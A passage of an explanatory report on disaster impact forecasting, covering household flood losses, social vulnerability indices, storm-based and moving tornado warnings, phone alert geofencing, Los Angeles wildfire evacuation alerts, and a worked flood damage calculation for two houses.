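| Sold livestock | 11 | 15 | 57 |
| Sold jewellery | 8 | 10 | 58 |

Scheduled Tribe households had among the smallest losses in money and were by far the most likely to sell what they lived on. However, there were only 61 of them, all in one district, where flash floods and erosion had been severe. Their distress may owe as much to the kind of flood as to poverty. Across the whole survey, median losses ranged from 100,000 rupees in one type of flood to over a million in another, a much wider spread than between most social groups. The evidence for the Scheduled Castes is sturdier, with roughly 400 households, and less dramatic. They borrowed more food and money than General households but were no more likely to mortgage land. (A family without land can't mortgage it, so even this is an imperfect measure of distress.)

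Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose the worst-hit wards, so their percentages aren't representative of Bihar, even though the sample was large. The data can still show how households in those wards differed.

Ranking households by expected loss in rupees would put owners of brick houses first, which might suit an insurer but not a relief office. Suppose one family owns 5 million rupees' worth of property and loses 820,000, while another owns 250,000 and loses 200,000. The first has lost 16% of its wealth and the second 80%. A more useful forecast for relief would give the chance that a household reaches a threshold such as having no habitable home, running out of food or having to sell its livestock. That forecast requires facts about savings and debts that weather services don't hold. Some needs are so widespread that relief offices don't have to know who is poor. During the flood,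 92% of the surveyed households ate less, so food should go to all of those wards.

Prasad and colleagues propose a formula to rank households by need:

Vulnerability = (exposure × sensitivity) / (adaptive capacity × coping capacity)

The idea is sensible, because a modest loss can ruin a household with nothing to fall back on. But the suggested scoring contradicts it. A household without credit or insurance gets about 0.9 for coping capacity, and one with them gets about 0.2. Since the formula divides by coping capacity, the insured household would be rated 4.5 times as vulnerable, all else being equal. Reversing the scores would fix this, but the formula would still need testing against what happened to people.

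### Longer warning in a simulated blackout

A forecast of hardship could also help to show who benefits from better warnings. *Multi-agent Modeling of Hazard-Household-Infrastructure Nexus for Equitable Resilience Assessment* (Esmalian, Wang and Mostafavi, 2021) simulates hurricanes cutting the power in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In the model, wind damages an artificial grid that resembles the county's real one, and the utility repairs it. Households hear about the storm, talk to one another and decide whether to prepare. How many days a household can tolerate without power depends on its preparations and on traits such as income and race, and it suffers hardship when the outage lasts longer. These rules are based on surveys conducted after three hurricanes.

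With 14 days' notice instead of seven, the peak share of households in hardship fell by around 8%. Members of racial minorities, the study's socially vulnerable group, benefited slightly more than white residents but remained more likely to suffer hardship. These results support the claim that longer notice helped everyone by similar amounts and so left the gap in place. That is milder than Esmalian and colleagues' conclusion that longer forewarning "would not necessarily reduce the societal impact for socially vulnerable populations". The benefit shrank in the strongest hurricanes, when outages outlasted most people's preparations. Two weeks is much more notice than people usually get of a hurricane.

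In the model, changing the order of repairs did more for equality. When the utility restored power first to areas with high social vulnerability scores, the chance of hardship fell by 8% for minorities and rose by 4% for white residents. The peak share of all households in hardship fell from about 54% to 47%. Real households may prepare more or less than the model assumes, but the mechanism is plausible, because an earlier warning helps only people who can afford supplies or have somewhere to go, while restored power helps everyone who gets it.

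### Can a community score replace household facts?

Emergency planners rarely know who has a ventilator or no savings, so they often use census data to score whole neighbourhoods. The best-known scores in the United States include the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It covers census tracts, which are small areas drawn up for statistics. Saba and Ash (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty due to sampling error in a social vulnerability index*, describe how it works. The CDC takes 16 variables in four themes:

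- Socioeconomic status: poverty, unemployment, housing costs, schooling and health insurance
- Household characteristics: people over 64, people under 18, disability, single parents and poor English
- Racial and ethnic minority status, the only variable in its theme
- Housing and transport: large apartment buildings, mobile homes, crowding, institutions such as nursing homes, and households without a vehicle

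It ranks all tracts on each variable, so a tract with more mobile homes than 90% of the others scores 0.9. It then adds up each tract's ranks and ranks the tracts by the total, which gives each a final score between 0 and 1.

Sources differ on how the CDC's social vulnerability index is calculated. According to Saba and Ash, the CDC ranks places on each of four themes and then adds the ranks, which would give minority status about a quarter of the total weight. Rufat, Tate and colleagues (2019), in *How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?*, describe an earlier version that adds 15 variables directly, without using the themes, so minority status would count for a fifteenth. Neither weighting is based on evidence about who suffers in disasters.

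The index also gives a tract the same score for every hazard, so mobile homes count as much in a heatwave as in a tornado. Its variables do not include air conditioning or electrical medical equipment, which matter a lot in heat and blackouts.

Rufat and colleagues tested the SVI and three other models on Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of New York and New Jersey in 2012. For each flooded tract, they took four outcomes from Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) records: the share of people who applied for aid, the share of renters with damaged belongings, the share of homes damaged, and property losses relative to house values. They controlled for water depth and for the similarity of neighbouring tracts. If an index is valid, tracts with higher scores should have higher values for all four outcomes. The SVI had no clear relationship with applications for aid, and tracts with higher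 SVI scores had lower values for the other three outcomes.

The University of South Carolina's Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) did somewhat better. It statistically condenses 27 variables into a few underlying factors, and tracts with higher scores tended to have more aid applications and more damaged homes. Even so, SoVI and water depth together explained only about 2% of the variation in applications between tracts. Adding data from neighbouring tracts to the model raised this to 69%, so nearly all of the explanation came from geography.

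One reason for the poor results is that the same characteristic doesn't make people equally vulnerable everywhere. Not owning a car is a serious handicap in a rural evacuation. But in the Sandy data, the areas with a high share of renters without cars were mostly in Manhattan, where homes are expensive and people take the subway.

The most successful approach grouped tracts by typical combinations of characteristics. Tracts with many older people, nursing home residents and others with special needs did worse on all four outcomes. The group labelled "high vulnerability" stood out only for property loss. This suggests that specific facts are more useful than a general score, though the evidence comes from one storm and Rufat and colleagues ran more than a hundred statistical tests. Some earlier studies had found that SoVI predicted property losses or how many residents returned. But only about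 half of the 11 validation studies that Rufat and colleagues reviewed allowed for the strength of the hazard, and only one allowed for similarity between neighbours.

The scores are also less exact than they look, because the census data behind them come from a survey. For 17,113 tracts in the south-eastern United States, Saba and Ash drew new values for the variables 10,000 times within their margins of error and recalculated the SVI each time. About a third of tracts ranked differently than in the official index. The household characteristics theme, which includes age and disability, was the least certain, and rural tracts were generally less stable than urban ones.

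Area scores can still be useful. A utility repairs lines that serve whole neighbourhoods, so a neighbourhood score suits its decision, as in the Texas simulation. The same score is much less suitable for advising a household.

### Predicting needs instead of scores

Newer models are designed to predict particular needs directly. Roderick, Tremblay and Kohli, in *When Vulnerability Drives Action*, present the Local Impact Vulnerability Assessment (LIVA), which combines data on housing, income, health and hazard exposure with FEMA's records of past disasters. It uses two machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees to learn which communities needed which kinds of help after which hazards. For example, a community might have a high predicted need for medical support in a power outage but a low predicted need for housing repairs after a storm.

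The researchers used federally declared disasters from 2018 to 2025 and tested LIVA on cases it was not trained on, including later ones. Its predictions correlated substantially better with FEMA's records than the SVI, SoVI and two other indices did. Access to health care and preventive care was informative, as were the more usual facts about housing and income.

That is an advantage over a single score for every hazard, but the comparison favours LIVA because it was fitted to FEMA's records and the older indices were not. A harder test would compare LIVA with a simple model trained on the same records using only the strength of the hazard and the size of the population.

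FEMA's records are also an incomplete measure of need, because people who never apply for help may not appear in them. If people with little English or no internet access apply less often, LIVA could underestimate need in their neighbourhoods. The same problem may partly explain why the SVI performed poorly after Sandy. LIVA also makes predictions for communities, not individual homes. A county could use them to prepare for many requests for medical help in a blackout and to bring in generators, but somebody would still have to find out which homes have a ventilator.

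## What happened when warnings were issued for smaller areas?

Until October 2007, a tornado warning in the United States covered one or more whole counties. The typical county that a tornado strikes covers about 1,000 square miles, but the average tornado damages only 0.3 square miles (Sutter and Simmons, 2010, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*). The National Weather Service now issues storm-based warnings, for which forecasters draw a polygon around the land the storm is likely to cross in the next half hour or hour, regardless of county lines.

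In *Socio-Economic Impacts of Storm-based Warnings*, Jacks and Ferree set out the agency's reasons shortly before the change. County warnings told many people to take shelter from storms that were never going to reach them, and some research suggested that repeated warnings of this kind desensitized the public. The problem was worst in the West, where counties can be very large. San Bernardino County in California, for example, is 13 times the size of Rhode Island. In a 2005 trial, the forecast offices that drew smaller areas cut the area under warning by 70% on average.

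For a single house, the change is large in relative terms and small in absolute ones. If a tornado touches down somewhere in a warned county, the average house there has about a 1 in 3,300 chance of being in the damaged area. With 70% less land under warning, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. But about three-quarters of tornado warnings in 2004 had no tornado at all, so the chance of damage for a house under warning was nearer 1 in 13,000 before the change and 1 in 4,000 after it. (This assumes that houses are evenly spread and that the tornado is an average one. A violent tornado damages far more land.)

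### The cost of taking shelter

The economists Sutter and Simmons estimated how much time people spent under county warnings. For each warning from 1996 to 2004, they multiplied the county's population by the warning's length. On average, there were 3,500 warnings a year, each covering 98,000 people for 41 minutes. That amounts to 234 million person-hours a year, or roughly 50 minutes for every American.

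They valued each hour of this time at the average wage of $17.42 for people with jobs and at half that for everyone else. The annual cost came to $3.02 billion, nearly two-thirds of their estimate of the total cost of tornadoes to the country. A later article, *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, values the same 234 million hours at $2.7 billion.

Both figures are upper limits, because they assume that everyone under a warning stops what they are doing until it ends, and many people don't. The later article estimates that storm-based warnings would reduce the time people spend under warning by over 160 million person-hours a year, but the time they spend sheltering by only 66 million hours, worth $750 million. That value is uncertain, and the article gives a 95% chance that the saving exceeds $100 million. These figures are also predictions based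 on the smaller warned area, not measurements of what people did after 2007.

The old county warnings may still have been worth issuing. Sutter and Simmons value a life at $7.6 million, so the warnings' full cost of $3.02 billion is equivalent to about 400 deaths. They calculate that about 960 Americans would die in tornadoes each year at the death rates of the 1920s, when there were no warnings, compared with the actual figure of 59. County warnings were therefore worth their full cost if they accounted for at least somewhat under half of that improvement. Warnings covering 70% less area would need to prevent only about 120 deaths a year.

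### A perfect score in Tuscaloosa

On 27 April 2011, a single storm crossed Alabama and produced two violent tornadoes that together killed 86 people. The first struck Tuscaloosa and Birmingham. The Birmingham forecast office issued six warnings for the storm over nearly four and a half hours. Each warning contained a tornado, and both tornadoes had a warning, so the official probability of detection was 1 and the false alarm ratio was 0. Warnings covered 184 of the 186 minutes that the tornadoes were on the ground.

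In an analysis on the National Severe Storms Laboratory website, Greg Stumpf, a meteorologist working on warning methods for the National Weather Service, scored the same warnings minute by minute on a grid of one-kilometre squares. A square counted as hit in any minute when the tornado was within five kilometres of it. He found that the warnings still covered 99% of the hits, but the false alarm ratio was 0.99 instead of 0. At any given minute, more than 99% of the land under warning was over five kilometres from the tornado.

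That figure overstates false alarms, because it counts a town as falsely warned during the half hour before the tornado arrives. Stumpf tried a second method that follows each square over time and counts an unbroken spell of warning as a single case. If the tornado comes within five kilometres at some point, the whole spell counts as a hit. With this method, the false alarm ratio fell to 0.80, according to NSSL's *Creating Verification Numbers Part 4*. About 10,300 square kilometres were under warning for an average of 40 minutes without the tornado coming near.

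A set of warnings with no official false alarms was a false alarm for about four-fifths of the places it covered, because the official score counts whole polygons instead of places. That fraction understates how often warned places escaped damage, since a house four kilometres from a tornado counts as a hit but will usually be undamaged.

Stumpf then tested how the size of the warning affects the scores. In NSSL's *The Benefits of Geospatial Warning Verification*, he replaced the real warnings with artificial ones that the forecasters' software would draw by default for this storm. Each lasted an hour and widened from 20 kilometres at the storm's current position to 30 kilometres at its predicted position, to allow for errors in the predicted path. He repeated the test with warnings four times as wide and with much narrower ones.

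| Width at start and end | Detection, minute by minute | False alarm ratio, minute by minute | Detection, by place | False alarm ratio, by place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 10 km | 0.67 | 0.942 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 20 and 30 km | 0.98 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.68 |
| 80 and 120 km | 1.00 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The minute-by-minute false alarm ratios are all close to 1, where small differences in the ratio mean large differences in the amount of false warning. A ratio of 0.942 means 16 falsely warned squares for each one correctly warned. At 0.977 there are 43, and at 0.996 about 260. Quadrupling the width therefore added the last 2% of detection but produced about six times as much false warning.

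Narrowing the boxes removed most of the false alarms but had a worse drawback, leaving more than a third of the places the tornado came near without a warning. A score that treats misses and false alarms alike ranks the narrow boxes first, but hardly anyone in a tornado's path would prefer them. Stumpf attributes the misses to each box staying fixed for an hour, so that the storm left the warned area when it changed course. The narrow boxes might have done much better if forecasters had redrawn them every few minutes. The results also come from one long-lived, isolated storm, and a cluster of short-lived storms could give quite different numbers.

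*Examining potential improvements to severe weather warnings from a geospatial verification perspective* (Stumpf, Stough and Smith, 2011) points out that, after the switch to storm-based warnings, a single report of severe weather still made the entire polygon count as correct. This rule can reward forecasters for being vague. NSSL's *Examining warning practices for QLCS tornadoes* gives the example of a line of storms with five places where a tornado could form, and one does. A forecaster who draws one big box around the whole line gets a false alarm ratio of 0, while one who draws five small boxes gets 0.8, despite warning much less land.

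Shorter warnings have the same drawback as narrow ones, because reducing a warning's duration or area doesn't make forecasters better at predicting where a tornado will go. The National Weather Service shortened its tornado warnings in 2012. According to earlier research summarised in *Analyzing Tornado Warning Performance during Individual Storm Life Cycles* (Chamberlain, Flournoy and colleagues, 2023), false alarms fell, but so did detection, and overall skill hardly changed.

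### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

Forecasters could reasonably accept many false alarms if these only wasted people's time, but false alarms would do much more harm if they taught people to ignore the next warning. Many forecasters fear this, and after the April 2011 tornadoes, AlabamaWX's *The Warning Process Must Get Better* blamed years of false alarms for apathy that could have led to deaths. However, a 2007 review by Barnes and colleagues, which Sutter and Simmons quote, concluded that evidence for such a "cry-wolf effect" in natural hazards "has not been forthcoming".

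Sutter and Simmons estimated how deaths and injuries from almost 21,000 US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 varied with the false alarm ratio in the same state over the previous 12 months. They controlled for the tornado's strength, the time of day, the share of mobile homes and other factors. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio, for example from 0.70 to 0.82, was associated with 10% more deaths and 9% more injuries.

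*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* measured the false-alarm ratio over several kinds of area and lengths of time. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect was about as large as that of longer lead times. The paper concludes that the National Weather Service could not save lives just by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

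These numbers warrant caution because a few unusual disasters could have a large influence on them. Half of the deaths occurred in 41 tornadoes, fewer than 0.2% of the total. The regression also associates warnings of 16 to 30 minutes with about 50% more deaths than no warning at all, which Sutter and Simmons suspect is an anomaly. The results for injuries are more reassuring because they point in the same direction and injuries occurred in nearly 2,000 tornadoes.

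A second problem is that nobody observed how people responded. States with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as having storms that are harder to detect on radar. Inferring that individuals ignored warnings because their state had many false ones also risks the ecological fallacy. Surveys and experiments measure individual responses more directly, and later ones have tended to find weaker effects or none. But what people say they would do, or do in a laboratory, may not match what they do during a real warning.

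A modest effect seems more likely than no effect or one at the top of the 12% to 29% range. It would be another argument for smaller warnings, because a household under storm-based warnings hears fewer alarms that don't concern it, even if the official false alarm ratio stays the same. The regression can't test this, since its data end before 2007.

### Warnings that move with the storm

Storm-based warnings still have edges, and a long-lived storm crosses several of them. The forecaster issues a warning for a polygon that lasts 30 or 45 minutes and, as the storm nears the far end, issues another for the area beyond it. A family just inside the far end of the first polygon may get more than half an hour's notice, while neighbours just outside it get a few minutes.

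Stumpf and Gerard (2021), in *National Weather Service Severe Weather Warnings as Threats-in-Motion*, describe a tornado that hit Lee County, Alabama, on 3 March 2019. It touched down in the next county 41 minutes after that county was warned. Lee County was warned only five minutes before the tornado crossed the county line. Of the 23 people who died, 19 were in a place that had eight minutes' notice.

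Stumpf and Gerard propose a system called Threats-in-Motion, in which software moves the warning polygon forward with the storm every minute. The polygon takes in new places at the front and drops places the storm has passed. The forecaster corrects the polygon's speed, direction and shape about every 15 minutes. If nobody has done so for a set time, such as half an hour, the polygon stops moving.

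They reconstructed past storms with both kinds of warning, using the same default shapes and the times of forecasters' actual decisions. In Lee County, the place that had eight minutes' notice would have had 44 minutes. For the 2011 Tuscaloosa storm, average lead time rose from 24 minutes to 40 with a moving 30-minute warning, and to 55 with a moving warning that kept the longer durations forecasters chose that day. The average time a place spent under a false warning fell from 38 minutes to 29 with the 30-minute warning and 32 with the longer one.

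Making fixed warnings longer would not achieve this. For an invented storm moving in a straight line, fixed 30-minute warnings gave an average lead time of 30 minutes and moving ones gave 45. Fixed 60-minute warnings gave 58 minutes, but the average false warning grew from 36 minutes to 49, and lead times still varied much more from place to place than with moving warnings.

In a simpler calculation for 433 long-lived tornadoes between 2007 and 2020, Stumpf and Gerard found that 77% of the minutes on the ground had a lead time of less than half an hour. With moving warnings, the share would have been 23%. The calculation is a best case in some respects, because it leaves out tornadoes that never had a warning and assumes that forecasters would have kept each warning going without a gap.

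Moving warnings also can't help until forecasters have issued the first polygon, so Threats-in-Motion would help most with the storms that forecasters already handle best. Chamberlain and colleagues studied 3,991 tornadoes in outbreaks from 2008 to 2014. Where a storm produced several tornadoes, 68% of the first ones had a warning in advance, compared with 85% of those in the middle of the sequence. For storms that produced only one tornado, the figure was 56%.

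The benefit of the extra minutes is disputed. Sutter and Simmons found no further reduction in casualties beyond about 15 minutes' notice, which is enough time to reach an inner room. On that evidence, raising the average from 24 minutes to 40 would achieve little, while raising eight minutes to 44 could save lives. But they measured lead time until the tornado touched down, wherever that was. By that definition, the Lee County tornado had 41 minutes' notice, even though most of its victims had eight. This may partly explain why long lead times were associated with so many deaths in their data. Half an hour's notice could also matter a great deal to people in mobile homes, who need to drive to a safer building.

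A moving boundary creates its own problems. In southern Mississippi on 12 April 2020, two tornado-producing storms followed nearly the same path 45 minutes apart. In Stumpf and Gerard's reconstruction, the second storm's moving warning covered places that the first storm's warning had just left. People there would have stayed under warning for about 25 minutes, instead of 14, after their tornado had passed. That may have been the right advice with another storm coming, but it shows that an automatic "all clear" isn't simple.

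Later tests found that the polygons can also jump when a forecaster corrects them, if the storm has sped up or turned since the last correction. For *Emergency Manager Preferences for Rapidly Updating Severe Weather Warnings* (2025), Maciag, Obermeier and colleagues showed simulations of such changes to 21 emergency managers from across the United States, then questioned them in surveys and focus groups. The managers were optimistic about rapidly updating warnings overall. Their main worry was that a town could go in and out of a warning several times in a short period, confusing residents and the people who have to sound the alarms.

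The group was small and could only predict how the public would react. The worry is still reasonable, because a family that has left its shelter after an "all clear" may not go back. One compromise is a less automatic version that its developers call "Tiny" Threats-in-Motion. Manross, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hazards Forecasting and Decision Support through NOAA Testbeds and Proving Ground*, explain that the forecaster moves the polygon forward by hand and reissues it when necessary. This should mean fewer jumps, but the warning advances less steadily from minute to minute.

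### Phones outside the boundary

A precise warning polygon is of little use if everyone in the region gets the alert. Since November 2017, US phone companies have had to send Wireless Emergency Alerts, loud phone messages that require no sign-up, to the best approximation of the area an official draws, even if that area is smaller than a county. A stricter rule since December 2019 requires them to reach the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, according to FEMA. Signals from phone masts can't be aimed that finely, so the alerts rely on geofencing, in which the phone receives the boundary with the alert, checks its own location, and stays silent if it is outside.

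The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone companies, tested the system with 37 local agencies. Its *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023) reports that 91% of 518 volunteers inside the target areas received the alert. Many people outside those areas also received it. Among 4,768 phones that displayed it beyond the permitted margin, the median phone was 3.13 miles past the margin, and a tenth were more than 11.76 miles past it.

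An overshoot of three miles hardly matters for a tornado warning, but it would make it pointless to alert a single neighbourhood. Adding three miles to either side of a tornado warning 30 kilometres wide makes it about a third wider. The urban targets in the test covered only half a square mile, and a circle reaching as far as the median phone would have had more than 80 times that area.

Old phones were part of the problem, since only 49% of the phones the FCC could identify were capable of geofencing. But capable phones failed too. In two counties, volunteers with 56 such phones stood just outside the target area, and 68% of the phones wrongly displayed the alert. With so few phones, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Some owners may have switched off location services, which would prevent geofencing from working and raise the measured failure rate. However, a phone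 that never received the alert counted as a success, which would lower it.

The test is less useful for estimating how many people get an alert in error, because the survey mostly didn't record phones that correctly received nothing. The 3.13-mile figure therefore covers only phones that received the alert in error. The FCC was still seeking approval to continue its tests in February 2026, and newer phones may do better. Phone companies also faced a December 2026 deadline to add maps that show people where they are in relation to the emergency, which would help those who receive an alert meant for somewhere else.

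### Too wide and too late in Los Angeles

In January 2025, wildfires in Los Angeles County led to both kinds of error within two days. On the afternoon of 9 January, officials tried to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, but it went to the whole county, nearly 10 million people. According to *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025), this happened because the software failed to pass the boundary of the target area to the federal alert system, probably due to a network fault. The software also didn't notify the operators that the boundary was missing.

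The county cancelled the alert in under three minutes but took about 20 more minutes to send a correction. The wording made the mistake worse because it was vague about the area, so people far from the fire couldn't easily tell that the alert wasn't for them. If an alert names the place, people can still understand it when it is sent to the wrong area. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that the software company has since added safeguards and that the system now warns operators before they send anything county-wide.

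The opposite problem had arisen two nights earlier, during the Eaton Fire. The county draws evacuation zones in advance so that officials do not have to draw an area by hand in an emergency. In Altadena, one zone boundary was Lake Avenue, a north–south street. Zones east of it were under evacuation orders from 7:26 p.m. on 7 January, but zones west of it did not get orders until about 3:25 a.m. the next day. LAist reported that all but one of the fire's 19 deaths were west of Lake Avenue.

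Official reviews agree on much of what went wrong. High winds had grounded all aircraft, so commanders could not see in the dark where the fire was going, and other large fires were occupying crews. The county hired a consulting firm, McChrystal Group, whose *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found "no single point of failure" but a series of weaknesses. Policies conflicted on who could order an evacuation, the emergency management office had too few staff, and many residents didn't understand the zones.

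The most damaging claim was that officials may have missed a chance to order evacuations earlier. McChrystal Group's original review said that fire department staff in the field recalled suggesting shortly before midnight, more than three hours before the orders went out, that they should cover the foothills of Altadena as far west as La Cañada. The fire department commissioned a second firm, Citygate Associates, which then checked phone records and messages. Its *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) concluded that the conversation was about Sierra Madre, on the eastern side of the fire, and that there was "no failure" to request the western orders sooner.

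McChrystal Group's *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) accepts that the text messages name only two zones in Sierra Madre and do not confirm the earlier account, but it leaves the review's other findings unchanged. The messages are better evidence than memories of a chaotic night, so the claim that commanders ignored a request for western Altadena now looks weak. But it is still uncertain what was said in the phone call before the messages. The state's attorney general has opened an investigation into the county's response, according to Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*.

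Even if commanders acted reasonably on what they knew, the warning came too late for some residents. By Citygate Associates' own timeline, commanders learned at about 2:18 a.m. that the fire was spreading into north-western Altadena. The list of zones reached the emergency operations centre at about 3:00 a.m., and the orders went out 25 minutes later. The main fire front did not cross Lake Avenue until about 5:13 a.m., but parts of western Altadena were in danger before anyone there had been told to leave.

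In hindsight, if officials had treated Altadena as a single zone, they would have ordered the western side to evacuate in the early evening. That doesn't make large zones better in general, since commanders had to weigh the danger against displacing thousands of people, and some cities east of the fire debated with them that evening how many to move. But the boundary of a small zone needs to reflect where the hazard could spread, and Lake Avenue, though convenient for organising an evacuation, was no barrier to a fire in hurricane-force winds.

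Commanders believed that ordering everyone out as far as Lake Avenue already left a wide margin to the west of the fire. In January 2025 the county had no policy of warning the zones next to those under an evacuation order, although officials sometimes did. The default tornado polygon, by contrast, widens automatically from 20 to 30 kilometres because forecasters expect some error in the storm's predicted path.

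## How is an impact forecast for a household made?

An impact forecast for a household estimates how likely a hazard is to harm one home and the people in it. For a flood, the calculation has six steps:

1. List the possible outcomes, such as different peak river levels, and give each a probability.
2. For each outcome, work out the strength of the hazard at the address, such as the water level outside.
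3. Add the facts about the building and its occupants that affect the harm, such as the height of the floor or a resident's need for electrical medical equipment.
4. Use a vulnerability function to convert the strength of the hazard into harm.
5. For each kind of harm, add up the probabilities of the outcomes that cause it.
6. Advise the household to act if the probability is above the threshold at which acting pays.

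Forecasters usually get the list of outcomes from an ensemble, a batch of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. Li (2026), in *Inunda*, ran a flood model once for each of 18 forecasts of the rain that caused the flash flood near Kerrville, Texas, in July 2025. The model divided the land into squares 30 metres across. If nine of the 18 runs put more than 10 centimetres of water on a square, its flood probability was 50%. The share of runs is not automatically a calibrated probability, because all 18 can make the same mistake. The area with a probability above 50% shrank from about 95 square kilometres in forecasts made 5.8 hours before the peak to 36 square kilometres in those made 1.8 hours before it, as the runs came to agree on where the water would go. These maps complete the first two steps but don't include floor heights or residents.

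A vulnerability function is a curve or table that gives the expected harm from a hazard of a given strength. For flood damage, it usually gives the share of a building's value lost at each depth of water above the floor. Engineers also use fragility curves, which give the probability that a structure reaches a certain state, such as collapse, under a given load. With a fragility curve, step 5 multiplies the probability of each outcome by the probability of harm in that outcome, then adds the products.

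### Two houses on one street

A river forecast typically gives the flow at a gauge in cubic metres per second. Hydrologists convert the flow to a water level with a rating curve, which they draw from past measurements of flow and level at that gauge. They then use a flood model or map to estimate the water level in the street from the level in the river.

Suppose this produces four possible peak levels outside two neighbouring houses, which stand on ground 5.0 metres above the gauge's zero mark. Number 12 has its floor at 5.2 metres, and number 14, up a flight of steps, has its floor at 5.8 metres. Each house, including its contents, is worth 200,000. These numbers and the damage figures below are invented for illustration.

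| Peak level | Probability | Depth in no. 12 | Damage to no. 12 | Depth in no. 14 | Damage to no. 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 50% | dry | 0 | dry | 0 |
| 5.5 m | 25% | 0.3 m | 40,000 | dry | 0 |
| 6.0 m | 15% | 0.8 m | 70,000 | 0.2 m | 30,000 |
| 6.8 m | 10% | 1.6 m | 104,000 | 1.0 m | 80,000 |

The expected damage is:

Expected damage = V × Σ pⱼ × f(wⱼ − z)

Here V is the value of the house and its contents, pⱼ is the probability of outcome j, wⱼ is the water level in that outcome and z is the height of the floor. The vulnerability function f gives the share of the value lost at each depth, for example 20% at 0.3 metres and 40% at 1 metre. It is zero if the water stays below the floor. For number 12, the expected damage is 10,000 + 10,500 + 10,400 = 30,900. For number 14, it is 4,500 + 8,000 = 12,500. The chance of water over the floor is 50% at number 12 and 25% at number 14.

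The average of the four river levels, weighted by probability, is about 5.2 metres, which is level with the floor of number 12. A forecaster who put only that average into the formula, instead of all four levels, would predict almost no damage to either house.

Suppose the neighbours can each hire a barrier for 6,000 that keeps out water up to 0.6 metres above the floor but does not help in deeper water. At number 12, the barrier helps only if the river peaks at 5.5 metres, so it has a 25% chance of preventing 40,000 of damage. The cost-loss ratio is 6,000/40,000, or 15%, which is below 25%, so the barrier is worth hiring. At number 14, it helps only if the river peaks at 6.0 metres, so it has a 15% chance of preventing 30,000 of damage. The ratio there is 20%, which is above 15%, so the barrier is not worth hiring.

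Number 14 isn't safer in every respect. If the local substation floods at 5.4 metres, both houses have a 50% chance of losing power. If a resident of number 14 depends on an electric oxygen machine, a blackout is twice as likely as water in the house and much more dangerous to him. He should arrange a backup supply or leave, even though his expected damage is less than half his neighbour's.

Power cuts can affect more households than floodwater does. The 2022 floods around Brisbane, Australia, damaged an estimated 30,000 homes, businesses and vehicles, but 180,000 customers lost power for several days, according to Saunders, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven recommendations for enhancing real-time natural hazard warnings, communication, and response*. The only flood map the local government gave the public during the event was a fixed PDF of the greatest expected extent. It didn't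 show depths, so residents who knew their floor height still couldn't work out whether water would come in. Online maps for other Australian floods that year let people search for an address and see how many storeys were likely to flood.

The example also assumes that the depths are right. When Li reconstructed the flooding around Houston in Hurricane Harvey, the model's peak depths were off by an average of 0.67 metres, even though the model used measured rain rather than a forecast. That error is larger than the difference in floor height between numbers 12 and 14.

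### Physical laws or past cases

Modellers can work out each link in this calculation either from physical laws or from past cases. A process model uses physical laws. Li's flood model, for example, keeps an account of the water in every square of its grid:

∂h/∂t + ∂qₓ/∂x + ∂q_y/∂y = R − I

Here h is the depth of the water, qₓ and q_y are its flow in the two horizontal directions, R is rainfall and I is the water that soaks into the ground. The equation means that the water in a square gets deeper if more flows in or falls as rain than flows out or soaks away. In a second equation, water speeds up where its surface slopes more steeply and slows down over rough ground. The model needs data on terrain, rainfall, soil and land cover. A process model of damage would need similar detail about the building, such as its materials and the load its walls can bear.

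A statistical model learns the relationship from examples, so it needs many past cases in which somebody recorded both the hazard and its effects. This works well for river flow, because gauges have measured it daily for decades. *AIFL* (2026), which presents a global model of daily river flow, cites earlier work in which neural networks outperformed process models tuned to particular regions and made accurate predictions for rivers without gauges.

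Forecasts of heat deaths have to rely largely on statistics, because no physical law gives the number of people who will die at 35°C. Epidemiologists compare daily deaths with temperature over many summers and fit a curve. The curve describes a whole city's population, so applying it to one resident risks the ecological fallacy.

Statistical models can fail when conditions change. After a wildfire, for instance, scorched soil absorbs less rain. Li estimated that soil burned in a 2019 fire near the Rio Ruidoso in New Mexico could absorb 3.5 millimetres of rain an hour that year and 8.7 millimetres by 2025. In Li's process model, the same storm flooded 1.93 square kilometres just after the fire and 0.63 in 2025. A statistical model trained only on the years before the fire would have had no examples of flooding on the burned soil. But the process model also depended on past records, because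 Li adjusted the absorption rates until the simulated river flow matched the measured flow.

### Why records of harm are scarce

To estimate the damage curve for number 12 statistically, a modeller would want the measured water depth and repair bill for each of thousands of similar houses. Hardly anyone collects such data. Insurers record claims, but these leave out uninsured homes and may not include the depth. Hospitals record illnesses, but often not the weather that contributed to them, and privacy rules generally allow them to release only grouped figures. Houses that got wet without damage produce no claims, although the modeller needs data on them as much as on the ruined ones. Potter and colleagues began their 2022 workshops with a list of known research gaps, which included missing data on some kinds of loss and the question of how little data an impact-based warning service can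 manage with.

Even basic records of where it has flooded are incomplete. Google researchers tried to fill this gap by building Groundsource, an archive of floods drawn from news reports (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026, *Introducing Groundsource*). They used Google's language model, Gemini, to process articles in 80 languages and separate reports of real floods from warnings and policy discussions. They also used it to convert phrases such as "last Tuesday" into calendar dates and to identify each flood's location, down to a neighbourhood or street if the article names one. Groundsource has 2.6 million records of floods since 2000 in more than 150 countries, compared with about 10,000 entries in the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), an established archive run by the United Nations and the European Commission.

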